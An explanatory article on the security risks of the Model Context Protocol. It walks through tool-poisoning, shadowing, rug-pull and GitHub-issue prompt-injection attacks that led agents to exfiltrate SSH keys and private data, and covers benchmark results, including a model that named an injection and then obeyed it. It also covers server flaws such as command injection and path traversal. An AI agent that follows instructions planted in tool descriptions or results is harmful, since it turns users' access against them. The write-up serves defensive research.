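# Security Risks of the Model Context Protocol and the Ethics of Testing Third-Party Services

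## What is the Model Context Protocol, and whom does an agent trust when it uses it?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A chatbot or coding assistant that supports it can search a company's files, query a database or open a ticket in a bug tracker, using the same message format for each product. Such a program is called an AI agent when its language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Every connection also lets outside text and code into the user's work, and security researchers want to know how much harm this can cause. They often cannot find out using only their own equipment, because a single connection may run through systems that belong to several companies and individuals. Some of these owners forbid testing in their terms of service.

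Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the protocol in November 2024. Until then, developers often had to write a separate connector for each pairing of application and tool. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of 10 applications and 100 tools, which could need 1,000 connectors. If each application and tool implements the protocol once, only 110 implementations are needed. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block as a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation. The project's governance did not change, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, and by that date ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editor Visual Studio Code supported the protocol.

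At the time of the donation, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers (the programs that offer tools) and over 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript software development kits, the code libraries used to build MCP software. The tracker in *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* has the newest figures, drawn from public download statistics and the official registry. It shows about 656 million downloads of the same two kits in the 30 days to mid-November 2026, and 64,935 servers in the registry on 15 November. Of those servers, 16,264 first appeared in October 2026 and 173 in November 2025.

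Neither number is a count of users. An automated build may fetch the same library each time it runs, and a listed server may have no users. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a vaguer figure for actual use. It reports that "millions of people" use the more than 950 servers in Claude's directory every day.

### Host, client and server

The host is the AI application that the user opens, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools or data to the host. The host connects to each server through a separate client, which is a connector that runs inside the host. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of Visual Studio Code, which creates one client when a programmer connects it to the server for Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and a second client when the programmer adds a server that reads files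 on the computer.

The language model is separate from these three. The host sends it text and receives text back, and the protocol does not specify how the host does this.

Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts, and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) separates them by who decides when to use them. A tool is a function, and the model decides when to call it. A resource is material to read, such as a file, and the application attaches it. A prompt is a template that the user picks, often from a menu. A database server might offer a tool that runs queries, a resource that describes the tables, and a prompt with a few worked examples. Security work focuses mostly on tools because they act on the world and a model, not a person, chooses them.

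### One harmless call

The maintainers' post on the 28 July 2026 release, the current version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), contains a request that searches for otters. The post shows only the request, and the steps around it follow the specification in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

1. The client asks the server which tools it has. For each tool the server returns a name, a description in ordinary prose and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. Here the name is "search". The description might read "Search the web for a phrase".
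2. The host places this definition in the model's input, along with the definitions from other connected servers. The user's request follows, say "find me something about otters".
3. The model reads all of it and produces a short structured text that names the search tool and gives "otters" as the query. The model executes nothing itself.
4. The host may show the user this proposed call and ask for approval.
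5. The client sends the call to the server as one self-contained request, with the protocol version, the name of the application, the tool and the query. Under earlier versions the two sides first had to open a session.
6. The server runs its own code. It might look up "otters" in an index of its own, or it might pass the query to a commercial search engine under its own account.
7. The server returns a result, in this case text. The host adds that text to the conversation, and the model either writes an answer from it or calls another tool.

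At step 4, the Model Context Protocol specification states that there "SHOULD" always be a human who can refuse a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement, so a host that never asks the user can still conform. At step 6, the protocol defines the format of the request and the response, but the server's author decides what happens in between. The user sees a search for otters and can't check from the protocol alone what else the server did with the query.

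Text that the user did not write enters the model's input twice, first as the tool description and then as the tool's result. Either can carry a prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow someone other than its user or operator. Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

A description can also change after the user has read it. The specification allows a server's list of tools to vary over time, and a client detects a change only if it has subscribed to change notices or requests the list again. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a review of MCP deployments, the US National Security Agency (NSA) found that a server the user has already approved can often gain new capabilities or new access to data without fresh approval.

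The Model Context Protocol's architecture page specifies that the full conversation stays with the host and that servers should not "see into" one another. That isolation applies to the connections, but inside the host, the tools of all connected servers go into a single registry for the model, according to the protocol's documentation. A search server therefore cannot read a file server's files, but its description sits in the same input as the file server's, where it can influence what the model does with both.

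### Local and remote servers

A local server is a program that runs on the user's computer. The host starts it and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the basic text channels between programs on one machine. The specification calls this the stdio transport. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that host makers warn users that such a server runs with the same privileges as the client. Unless the user or the host confines it, a local weather server can therefore open the user's documents, like any other program the user starts.

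A remote server runs on someone else's machine, typically serves many clients at once, and communicates with them over HTTP. Its operator receives every query the model sends it and can replace the code at any moment without the user installing anything. Users who worry about the operator therefore have reason to prefer a local server, and the NSA advises organisations to run servers locally when possible. However, a remote server has no direct access to the user's disk, which is a reason to prefer it when the worry is the code itself.

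A "local" server runs on the user's own machine, but it may do nothing except forward requests to an online service. This matters for research as much as for privacy, because someone who tests such a server on a private laptop with forwarding switched on is sending test traffic to a company that has no part in the experiment.

### The parties behind one connection

The table follows the otter search through a remote server that uses an outside search engine. Several entries depend on who runs which machine, not on any protocol rule.

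| Party | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| User | The conversation, and as much of each call as the host displays | Which servers to connect; whether a call goes ahead, if the host asks |
| Host maker | The whole conversation passes through its software; whether the company keeps a copy depends on the product | What the model receives, and when the host asks for consent |
| Model provider | Everything the host sends to the model, including tool descriptions and results | The model, and so how readily it obeys text inside a result |
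| Server author | The query; on a local server, also whatever the user's account can open | Descriptions, code and results |
| Registry | The server's public listing, but no calls | Whether the listing stays up |
| Hosting company | In principle, all traffic on its machines | Whether the server runs, and in principle its code |
| Service behind the server | The requests it receives and the account they come from | The data it returns and the access it allows |

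One company can hold several of these positions. Anthropic makes both Claude Desktop and the model inside it, and a company like Sentry writes the MCP server for its own service. The positions can also belong to unrelated parties, as when a hobbyist runs a server on a rented machine and connects it to a service whose owner doesn't know the server exists.

According to the Model Context Protocol project, its official registry stores a server's name, location and startup instructions, while the code itself sits in general package registries such as npm and PyPI. The registry checks that the publisher controls the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name. Its maintainers can remove malicious entries, but they leave security scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces that copy their listings. Despite the registry's official status, an entry is therefore very little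 evidence that a server is safe, though it is decent evidence of who published it.

An agent also trusts the company that hosts the server, though this is easy to overlook. Cloudflare and Netlify both let customers run MCP servers on their platforms, and a smaller firm, Manufact, says in the Model Context Protocol release post that it hosts thousands. Other intermediaries may handle the traffic between the agent and the server. Since July 2026, the tool's name has been included in the request's header, the part that network equipment reads to route a message. Server authors can choose to copy individual inputs there too, but the specification warns them not to do this with passwords or personal data.

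The table omits the people who write the content that the service returns, because they have no formal place in the connection. A search for otters returns sentences from web pages, and the people who wrote those pages are unknown to everyone else in the chain, but their words still reach the model at step 7.

### Borrowed authority

A web search needs little authority from the user, but a server that reads someone's email or edits their code needs access to an account. Remote servers usually get this access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. The user approves the request on a consent page, and the application receives a token, a string of characters that it sends with each later request. The token carries only the permissions the user granted.

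How limited the access is depends on what the application asks for. The NSA reports that users of the MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub granted blanket access, so the tools could obtain read and write rights to both private and public repositories. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and many implementations leave out authentication. Jones (2026), in *MCP Is Growing Up*, a post for the Agentic AI Foundation, argues that the details of OAuth matter a great deal here because one client may connect to many servers and must keep their credentials separate. The Model Context Protocol's *MCP Roadmap* describes present authorisation as built around a person approving access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents acting for an absent user.

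Once a program holds such access, it can become a confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority for a person who lacks it. PolicyLayer's *Confused Deputy*, a security vendor's reference page, traces the idea to Hardy (1988). A server that holds a company-wide database key is an obvious candidate, because the database can verify the key but not which employee or outsider prompted the query. The Model Context Protocol guidance covers a more specific case, in which a server uses one fixed identity with an outside service for all its clients. The service may then apply a user's consent for one client to another that the user never approved.

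The agent is also a deputy, and arguably the most exposed one, because it holds the user's permissions for several servers and reads text from all of them. MCP's documentation says implementers should obtain consent and protect data, but it also says, in a line quoted by the NSA, that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." In practice, the user relies on the host maker to ask before risky calls, on the model provider to have trained the model to resist stray instructions, and on the server author to make the server do what its description says.

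Permission to test involves the same chain of parties. Users can consent to experiments on their own accounts and computers, but not on behalf of the hosting company or the search engine. A researcher who tests the otter server with a malformed query may have sent that query to both.

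## How can text from a tool or document redirect an agent?

A language model chooses each action from its whole input at once, so anyone whose words reach that input can try to steer the agent. Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, a benchmark of attacks on MCP systems, write the choice at turn t as follows:

cₜ = (h, p, Sₜ, R≤ₜ), aₜ ~ M(· | cₜ)

Here h is the host's fixed instruction, p is the user's task, Sₜ is the set of tool definitions available at that turn, and R≤ₜ is every tool result so far. Together they form the context cₜ. The model M gives each possible action a probability based on cₜ, and the next action aₜ is sampled from those probabilities. The user writes only p. Server authors write Sₜ, and R≤ₜ can come from anyone whose text a tool returns.

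The formula doesn't rank p above S or R. Host makers mark where each part begins, and model developers train their models to give the user's words more weight than those of a web page. These measures make a model less likely to follow instructions planted in outside text, but they can't rule it out. Language models have no equivalent of the protection in databases, where a program can send a query and a customer's name separately so that the database never runs the name as a command.

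Deleting every instruction from the tool descriptions would not help either, because good descriptions contain instructions. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran a simple scanner over 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers. It flagged nine, six of which only pointed the model to a neighbouring tool that suited the job better. A malicious description can have the same grammatical form, but its author has no right to give the instruction, and the wording is poor evidence of that. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, wrote in April 2025 that models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens" (tokens are the word fragments that models process). This is too strong for the best models of 2026, which often refuse malicious instructions, but a refusal is still not guaranteed.

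### Poisoned tool descriptions

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) gave tool poisoning its name. The company, which sells security software for agents, connected the AI code editor Cursor to a server of its own that offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained an instruction to read private files and pass their contents in an extra input field. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read a settings file that typically holds credentials for other MCP servers and an SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other machines. It sent both to the malicious server.

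Cursor asked for confirmation, but its dialog showed a shortened form of the call, and even the expanded view hid the key, so the user approved what looked like an addition. The attacker here is the server's author or someone who has altered the server. The attack misuses the user's access to files on the machine, which an adding tool doesn't need.

A poisoned tool does not have to run to redirect an agent. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the first benchmark of tool poisoning, is built around attacks in which the poisoned tool supplies only the text and the agent uses a legitimate tool to do the damage. A user who checks the approval dialogs for suspicious tools would therefore see only the legitimate one.

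Wang and colleagues also took injection texts from the tool results in an older benchmark and moved them into tool descriptions. Against the small model Qwen3-8B, these texts succeeded at most 0.1% of the time, while the team's own test cases succeeded 41.8% of the time with the model's reasoning mode on and about 14% with it off. The team says this is likely because a tool result is the newest text in the input and is relevant to the current task, while a description is one of many and has no effect until something makes it relevant. A model's resistance to injected results is therefore weak evidence that it will resist poisoned descriptions.

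### Injected content in tool results

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), which followed on 26 May, describes an attack that needs no malicious server. The researchers connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's official MCP server, using a demonstration account with a public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one that contained a prompt injection.

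The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue and copied information from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public one, where anybody could read it. The leaked details included the name of a private project, the fictional user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Only the person who wrote the issue has to be malicious. The proof of concept exploits no bug in the server, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out. It misuses the agent's access to the user's account, which let the agent reach the private data. Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. But according to Invariant Labs, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

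The company concluded that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by changing its server. In August, GitHub (2025) closed one route by scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. A salary is not a credential, so this scan would probably not have stopped the May demonstration.

### One server's text and another server's tools

In another experiment from its April post, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one that offered the adding tool again. The adding tool's description now contained a false rule about the email tool. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing.

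Text from the two servers appeared together only in the model's input. The user saw a trusted tool doing what it normally does. The wrong address appeared in the call's arguments, but the agent's messages never mentioned it. The attack misused the permission to send email, which the user had granted to the trusted tool's server.

Models seem to have trouble noticing when an attack alters one value in a call the user wanted. Averaged over the models in MCPTox, these attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks meant to make the agent perform an unwanted action succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user asked for the poisoned tool's supposed function, and 26.7% when a related request triggered them. Wang and colleagues suggest that an altered call is harder to detect because it still largely matches the user's intent.

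### Rug pulls

In a rug pull, a server is harmless when the user approves it, but its definition or behaviour later changes. The attack misuses approval that the user gave to a different text or program. The server's author may have planned the change from the start, or an intruder may have taken over a legitimate server. Invariant Labs compares the attack to a known problem with public code registries such as PyPI, where someone can upload a harmless package and add malicious code in a later version.

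Users often see no sign that a tool's description has changed. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of eleven agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, and found none that compares a tool's description with its earlier version. Such a comparison is easy, but many changes are presumably ordinary updates, and if a host warned about each one, users would learn to dismiss the warnings. Comparing descriptions also cannot reveal a change that affects only a remote server's code.

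### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The GitHub case has a structure that Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a comment on the disclosure, calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and the ability to send information out. As a data flow it looks like this:

- Untrusted content → model's input
- Private data → model's input
- Model's input → outbound channel → attacker

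All three parts need to be present for theft. Without any one of them, the attacker can do much less:

| Missing part | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The model or the user can leak data by mistake, but no outsider directs the leak |
| Private data | The attacker can make the agent send or publish things, but has no secret to gain |
| Outbound channel | The attacker can make the agent mislead the user or damage files, but learns nothing |

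The last row matters for agents with write access, because deleting a company's files needs no outbound channel. The outbound channel can also be hard to recognise. In the GitHub case it was a pull request, which coding agents routinely open.

With MCP, a user can easily assemble the full combination by accident, by connecting one server that reads web pages, another that opens files and a third that sends messages. Each server may be a reasonable product, but its author doesn't know which others the user has connected. A malicious server supplies two of the three parts itself. In the April experiment, the tool's description was the untrusted content and its spare input field was the channel for sending data out, so the attack only needed private files on the user's machine.

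### Seven applications in November 2025

Invariant Labs showed that these attacks can work, but not how common the weakness is. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compared seven applications. A journal article, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang, Tran and colleagues, 2026), reports the same November 2025 tests. Both papers call the applications "clients", though the MCP term is "hosts".

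The researchers, at the New York Institute of Technology in Vancouver, set up a malicious server on an isolated machine without real credentials. They connected each application to it and made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. They used four poisoned tools to try to make the agent read sensitive files, keep a log of all tool use, display a link with a hidden destination, and download and run a script. They rated a result "unsafe" if the attack went through undetected, "partial" if it ran with warnings or limitations, and "safe" if the application prevented it.

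| Application (model) | Read files | Log tool use | Deceptive link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor (several, default setting) | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1) | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
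| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow (Claude Opus 4) | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Five of the 28 verdicts are "unsafe", and four of those are for Cursor. Five of the seven applications did not check tool descriptions when the user connected a server, and the other two checked them only partially. According to the journal article, the approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline listed every value in a call, but the user had to scroll sideways to read long ones, so stolen text could sit outside the visible area.

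Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the tool could not produce a deceptive link, so passing is little evidence that they resist injection. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script when the researchers explicitly told them to, which shows a missing safeguard more than a hidden takeover. The papers' summaries are also more favorable than their table. They rank Cline among the most secure applications although it ran the script, and the journal article gives Claude Desktop a 0% attack success rate although its logging verdict is "partial".

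The journal article also argues that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, since the same model produced different outcomes in different applications. The results partly support this, as Claude Desktop and Claude Code differed on two attacks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the experiment can't separate the application's influence from the model's, because Cursor, which accounts for most of the contrast, used its default selection of models, and several of the "safe" verdicts came from the model's own refusal.

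### Eighteen models in July 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, varied the model and the framework separately. Between 22 and 24 July 2026 they ran 45 attack scenarios with 18 models in 12 configurations, eleven with a framework and one without. Each agent had a legitimate server with five working tools, a malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate "canary" server stood in for the attacker's machine and recorded whatever it received. The agents executed their calls, whereas earlier benchmarks such as MCPTox counted the calls that a model proposed.

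Of 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, 2,113 (22.9%) counted as successful attacks. The secret verifiably reached the canary server in 255 of them, or about 2.8% of all runs. Most of the other successful attacks ended in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call but transmitted nothing. A real attacker would probably have obtained the secret in between 2.8% and 22.9% of runs.

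The models differed far more than the frameworks:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in most of Huang and colleagues' tests, over seven times as often as against its successor, Sonnet 5. Their results from November 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how the same applications behave with current models. But newer models are not always safer, as the two Mistral models show. In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 wrote that it was looking at a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

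MCPTox (Wang et al., August 2025) tested 20 model settings with 1,348 cases built on 45 real servers. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model explicitly refused in fewer than 3% of cases, and more capable models tended to be more vulnerable. The last two findings no longer hold for the best models. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 runs, and Anthropic's newest models were the most resistant. *When the Manual Lies* (May 2026) reports success rates of 98% and 100% for two types of attack against GPT-4o, but the models it covers were already old when it appeared.

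Figures from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues measured a 70.9% success rate against DeepSeek-R1, while Shaikh and Montaruli measured 3.6%. The teams used different attacks and counted success differently, and they may also have used different releases of the model. Progress between models, such as from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5, is visible only within a single benchmark. Even then, Shaikh and Montaruli caution that their scenarios are based on published techniques, which may be in newer models' training data. A new attack written for a particular model could succeed more often than these rates suggest.

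### Is this a flaw of models or of MCP?

One can argue that MCP is not to blame for these attacks. Researchers described prompt injection through outside documents in 2023, a year before the protocol existed. The GitHub attack would work through any connection that gave an agent the same account access and let it read the same issue. Shaikh and Montaruli's data also support this argument. Nine of their twelve configurations had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none contained a deliberate defence. The exceptions had mechanical explanations. For example, the framework Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because it rejects a new tool whose name is already in use, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios. Almost all the resistance came from the models, so a model that never followed a stranger's instructions would make most of these attacks harmless.

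The objection is right about the root cause, but MCP changes who controls the tool descriptions. A developer who builds an agent with a fixed set of tools can write all the descriptions. MCP lets strangers write them, places them in the model's input before the user has asked for anything, and allows them to change afterwards. Shadowing and rug pulls depend on these features and would hardly arise in an application whose developer controlled every description. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) claims more broadly that MCP, unlike older interfaces such as REST, merges reasoning and control in one shared context. This seems less fair to MCP, because a model that reads a REST service's documentation merges them too.

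Some attacks on MCP systems bypass the model's judgement. Birhan and colleagues tested nine models with the same surrounding software and measured a mean attack success rate of 64.4%, ranging from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. These rates are much higher than Shaikh and Montaruli's, partly because the benchmark includes attacks that no model can observe. One of these, which redirects the network connection, worked against all nine models. In another, a malicious server reports that a task has succeeded while it opens remote access to the machine. A year earlier, *MCPSecBench* (2025) found that its protocol-side attacks succeeded every time on all three platforms it covered. Better models will not fix these problems, though malicious plug-ins and redirected connections are much older than MCP.

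There is some direct evidence that better models only partly fix the problem. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied a related interface through which websites offer tools to agents in a browser. It compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models. Two attacks that exploited how tools register succeeded every time against the older pair, and 94% and 100% of the time against the newer models. Three attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description were 13 to 18 percentage points less effective against the newer models.

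The protocol could also do more to establish who sent a message. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reports that the version of the specification it analysed relied on an encrypted connection and did not authenticate individual messages, prevent their replay or bind a server to the capabilities it had declared. Adding these protections would make impersonation harder, but they would not have helped in the GitHub case, because a legitimate server would have delivered the malicious issue with a valid signature.

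Most of the companies and projects involved consider the problem someone else's responsibility. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four of them, and all five were rejected. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit answered that hosts should review tool calls. LangChain, the most popular of the frameworks, replied that its library should pass on what the server provides and that validation belongs elsewhere. Microsoft answered that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, the company behind the framework Haystack, took a similar view but promised to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation. Microsoft's position is reasonable for a company that runs only its own servers, but poorly suited to public registries, where users choose servers made by strangers.

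## What flaws are found in MCP servers and in the way they are distributed?

An MCP server is an ordinary program as well as a source of text for a model. A coding mistake can let an outsider run commands on the server's machine, even if every tool description is accurate and the model follows only the user's instructions. Users can also pick a harmful server from a registry because its name looks right.

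### Four old kinds of flaw

Command injection, path traversal, SSRF and missing access control are older than MCP. Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, has had all four. IBM handles reports of flaws in Langflow and publishes bulletins about them, with a severity score from 0 to 10, where 9 and above is critical.

Command injection happens when a server builds an operating-system command from text sent by a caller. If the programmer doesn't keep that text separate from the command, whoever controls the text can add a command of their own, which runs with the server's privileges. IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*, a bulletin of 31 July 2026, describes a flaw of this kind with a score of 8.8. Langflow did not properly check the setting that holds the command for starting an MCP server, so anyone with an ordinary account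 could run commands on the machine hosting Langflow. SQL injection is the same mistake with a database query instead of an operating-system command.

Path traversal happens when a tool that should serve files from one folder accepts a file name that leads outside it. An outsider can then read other files, or overwrite them if the tool can write. According to the same bulletin, any logged-in Langflow user could read other users' documents, the database and the secret used to sign login tokens. IBM scored this at 6.5, which seems low because someone with this secret can usually forge a login for any account.

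In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an outsider chooses which address the server contacts. The server may be able to reach places the outsider cannot, such as an internal administration page or the service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. Any tool that fetches web pages for an agent can have this flaw if it accepts every address. IBM's August 2026 bulletin, *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal*, also covers SSRF.

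A server without access control doesn't check who is calling or whether that caller may use the function, so an attacker can simply call it. In June 2026, IBM reported a flaw with a severity score of 9.1 that let people without an account reach protected Langflow projects through one of Langflow's MCP connections and carry out operations there.

*Hunt Them All*, a study by Oliveira and Fiser for the security company Trend Micro, confirmed 93 exploitable flaws in the published code of MCP servers. Of these, 26% were SQL injection flaws, 22.5% let an outsider run code, 19% were path traversal flaws and 7.5% were faulty authentication.

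### When the caller is an agent

Ordinary web services have these flaws too, but an agent mainly changes who can reach them. An agent may copy part of a web page or bug report into a tool call, which gives the author of that text control over the input. That author can then reach an injection flaw even in a local server that accepts no network connections and is called only by a program on the user's own machine. Without an agent, such a flaw would seem almost harmless, since the user can already run commands on that machine.

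Oliveira and Fiser set aside 56.4% of the flaws they reviewed by hand as irrelevant in context, including some in local servers where anyone able to call the server would already have dangerous access. Yet 17% of the flaws in this category could let someone run code. The researchers describe how an attacker could redirect the application's requests to a malicious model and use a flawed local server to enter a private network.

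The server's own credentials increase the damage. In *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, a commentary on the Langflow flaws, Trent (2026) points to tools that accept a path, an address or a query and act on it with the server's authority. This is the confused deputy problem again, because an outsider with no rights in a company's database gets whatever rights the server has.

Agents also combine tools in ways that no programmer specified. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but rejects dangerous ones. The second tool checks the text of the command but not the contents of any file the command runs. Each tool looks reasonable in isolation, but together they allow dangerous commands to be written to a file and then run. Conventional code analysis misses this because neither tool calls the other,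 and they are connected only when a model or a user invokes them in sequence.

The team tested 20 reports of such combinations in an isolated environment and reproduced 19, which came from nine of 100 sampled servers. When they called only the last tool in each sequence, the harmful effect occurred in none of the 19 cases. A reviewer who approves tools one at a time could therefore approve every tool used in an attack.

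A model can occasionally help by refusing a suspicious call. This does not protect a server that lacks access control, because an attacker can bypass the model and contact the server directly.

### Langflow in October 2026

On 28 October 2026 IBM disclosed four more flaws in Langflow. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reproduces the bulletin's main details:

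| Flaw | Score | Account needed | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-93680 | 9.8 | No | Bypass authentication |
| CVE-2026-110186 | 9.8 | No | Run code on the server |
| CVE-2026-110193 | 8.8 | Yes, with few rights | Make Langflow's built-in assistant produce code that runs system commands |
| CVE-2026-110192 | 6.5 | Yes | Obtain poorly protected credentials |

All releases from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 had these flaws, and only version 1.13.0 fixed them. IBM offered no workaround for people who couldn't upgrade.

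Langflow can offer its workflows as tools to other AI applications, which makes it an MCP server. IBM described one of the flaws as code execution "exploitable through model context protocol tool enumeration". Tool enumeration is the request a client sends to get a list of a server's tools, and it is the first step in the otter search. Because the request only reads a list, developers may be tempted to leave it unprotected.

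IBM attributed another flaw to an incomplete fix for automatic login. When this setting is on, Langflow logs in every visitor as a superuser, with full rights and no password. It was on by default in version 1.12.8, although the code describes it as intended only for development environments. Trent treats the two critical flaws as a chain in which automatic login gives the attacker a superuser session and Langflow's MCP functions then let the attacker run code. The Hacker News points out that the bulletin did not specify whether servers with automatic login switched off were vulnerable.

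The third flaw in the table is a confused deputy problem in Langflow. A user with few rights could not run system commands, but could get the assistant to write code that ran them.

A public module for Metasploit, a widely used testing framework, already uses the authentication bypass to list a server's tools without credentials, though it runs no code. On 30 October neither critical flaw was in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, but six other Langflow flaws were. No attacks were confirmed in the first days after disclosure, but that is weak reassurance for anyone who ran an exposed installation. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) sensibly advises such operators to treat every key stored there as stolen.

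In August, IBM had reported another flaw that it attributed to an incomplete fix. Some MCP connections treated callers without any login as the superuser. Later that month, IBM's *Langflow is vulnerable to information disclosure* reported that Langflow stored the tools it had discovered under the server's display name alone, so two people who gave their servers the same name could receive each other's data.

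The errors are in Langflow's code and defaults, and another server could implement MCP without them. But MCP leaves authentication to the implementer, who has to get it right in many separate places, as Langflow's errors show.

### Is the way local servers start a vulnerability?

The official software development kits contain a function that starts local servers by running a command from the configuration. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this design a "critical, systemic vulnerability" at the core of MCP. OX Security sells tools for finding flaws in code.

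The danger arises when an outsider can write to the configuration, for instance through a web form for adding servers, because the application starts whatever program the outsider names. OX Security asked Anthropic to change the kits to run only programs declared in a manifest or commands on an approved list. Anthropic declined, according to OX Security. It called the behaviour expected and the launch mechanism a secure default, and it considered developers responsible for checking input.

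There is a good case for Anthropic's position. The function exists to start programs, most programming languages have one like it, and a user who installs a local server wants it to start. The mistake happens when an application passes a stranger's text to that function. An approved list would also help less than it seems to, because developers often start servers with general-purpose launchers, and permitting a launcher lets it download and run almost any package. OX Security found that Upsonic's approved list failed for this reason. In July, IBM fixed a Langflow flaw that it classified as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs.

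OX Security's best argument is that many unrelated teams made the same mistake. A developer who builds a settings page may not realise that one of its fields will be run as a command. If a function makes this mistake easy, its designers can prevent more harm with one change than thousands of developers can by each remembering a rule. KIberblick notes that Langflow, for example, was among the products in OX Security's April reports. In early July, IBM (2026) disclosed that Langflow was still starting local servers from configuration files it had not fully checked. If a project with IBM's security staff behind it keeps making this mistake, smaller projects will too.

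These arguments are compatible because the function can work as intended and still be a poor fit for web applications with many users. The evidence shows that many applications misuse a dangerous function, but not that every MCP installation is flawed. It also suggests that relying on developers to check their input has not worked well.

OX Security's numbers need similar care, because its headline puts the largest ones first:

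| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over 150 million | Downloads |
| Up to 200,000 | Estimated vulnerable instances, as an upper limit |
| Over 7,000 | Publicly accessible servers |
| 10 | Products listed with a specific flaw, under nine different CVE numbers |
| 6 | Live platforms on which OX Security ran commands |

Only the last two rows count systems for which OX Security reported a specific weakness. One installation may download a package many times. A program that contains the launch function can be exploited only if an outsider can influence what it launches, and many of the 150 million downloads presumably went to applications where only the user can edit the configuration.

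The findings about the ten products are still serious. At publication, OX Security listed three of them as patched. In the code editor Windsurf, text planted by an outsider could cause code to run without any action by the user. OX Security also calls Cursor, Visual Studio Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI vulnerable, but attacks on these require some user action.

### Look-alike names and hijacked listings

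Users face a different problem when the server itself is malicious. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. A developer with no connection to Postmark had published it under the company's name. The first fifteen versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every email. Koi Security estimated that the package was downloaded about 1,500 times a week.

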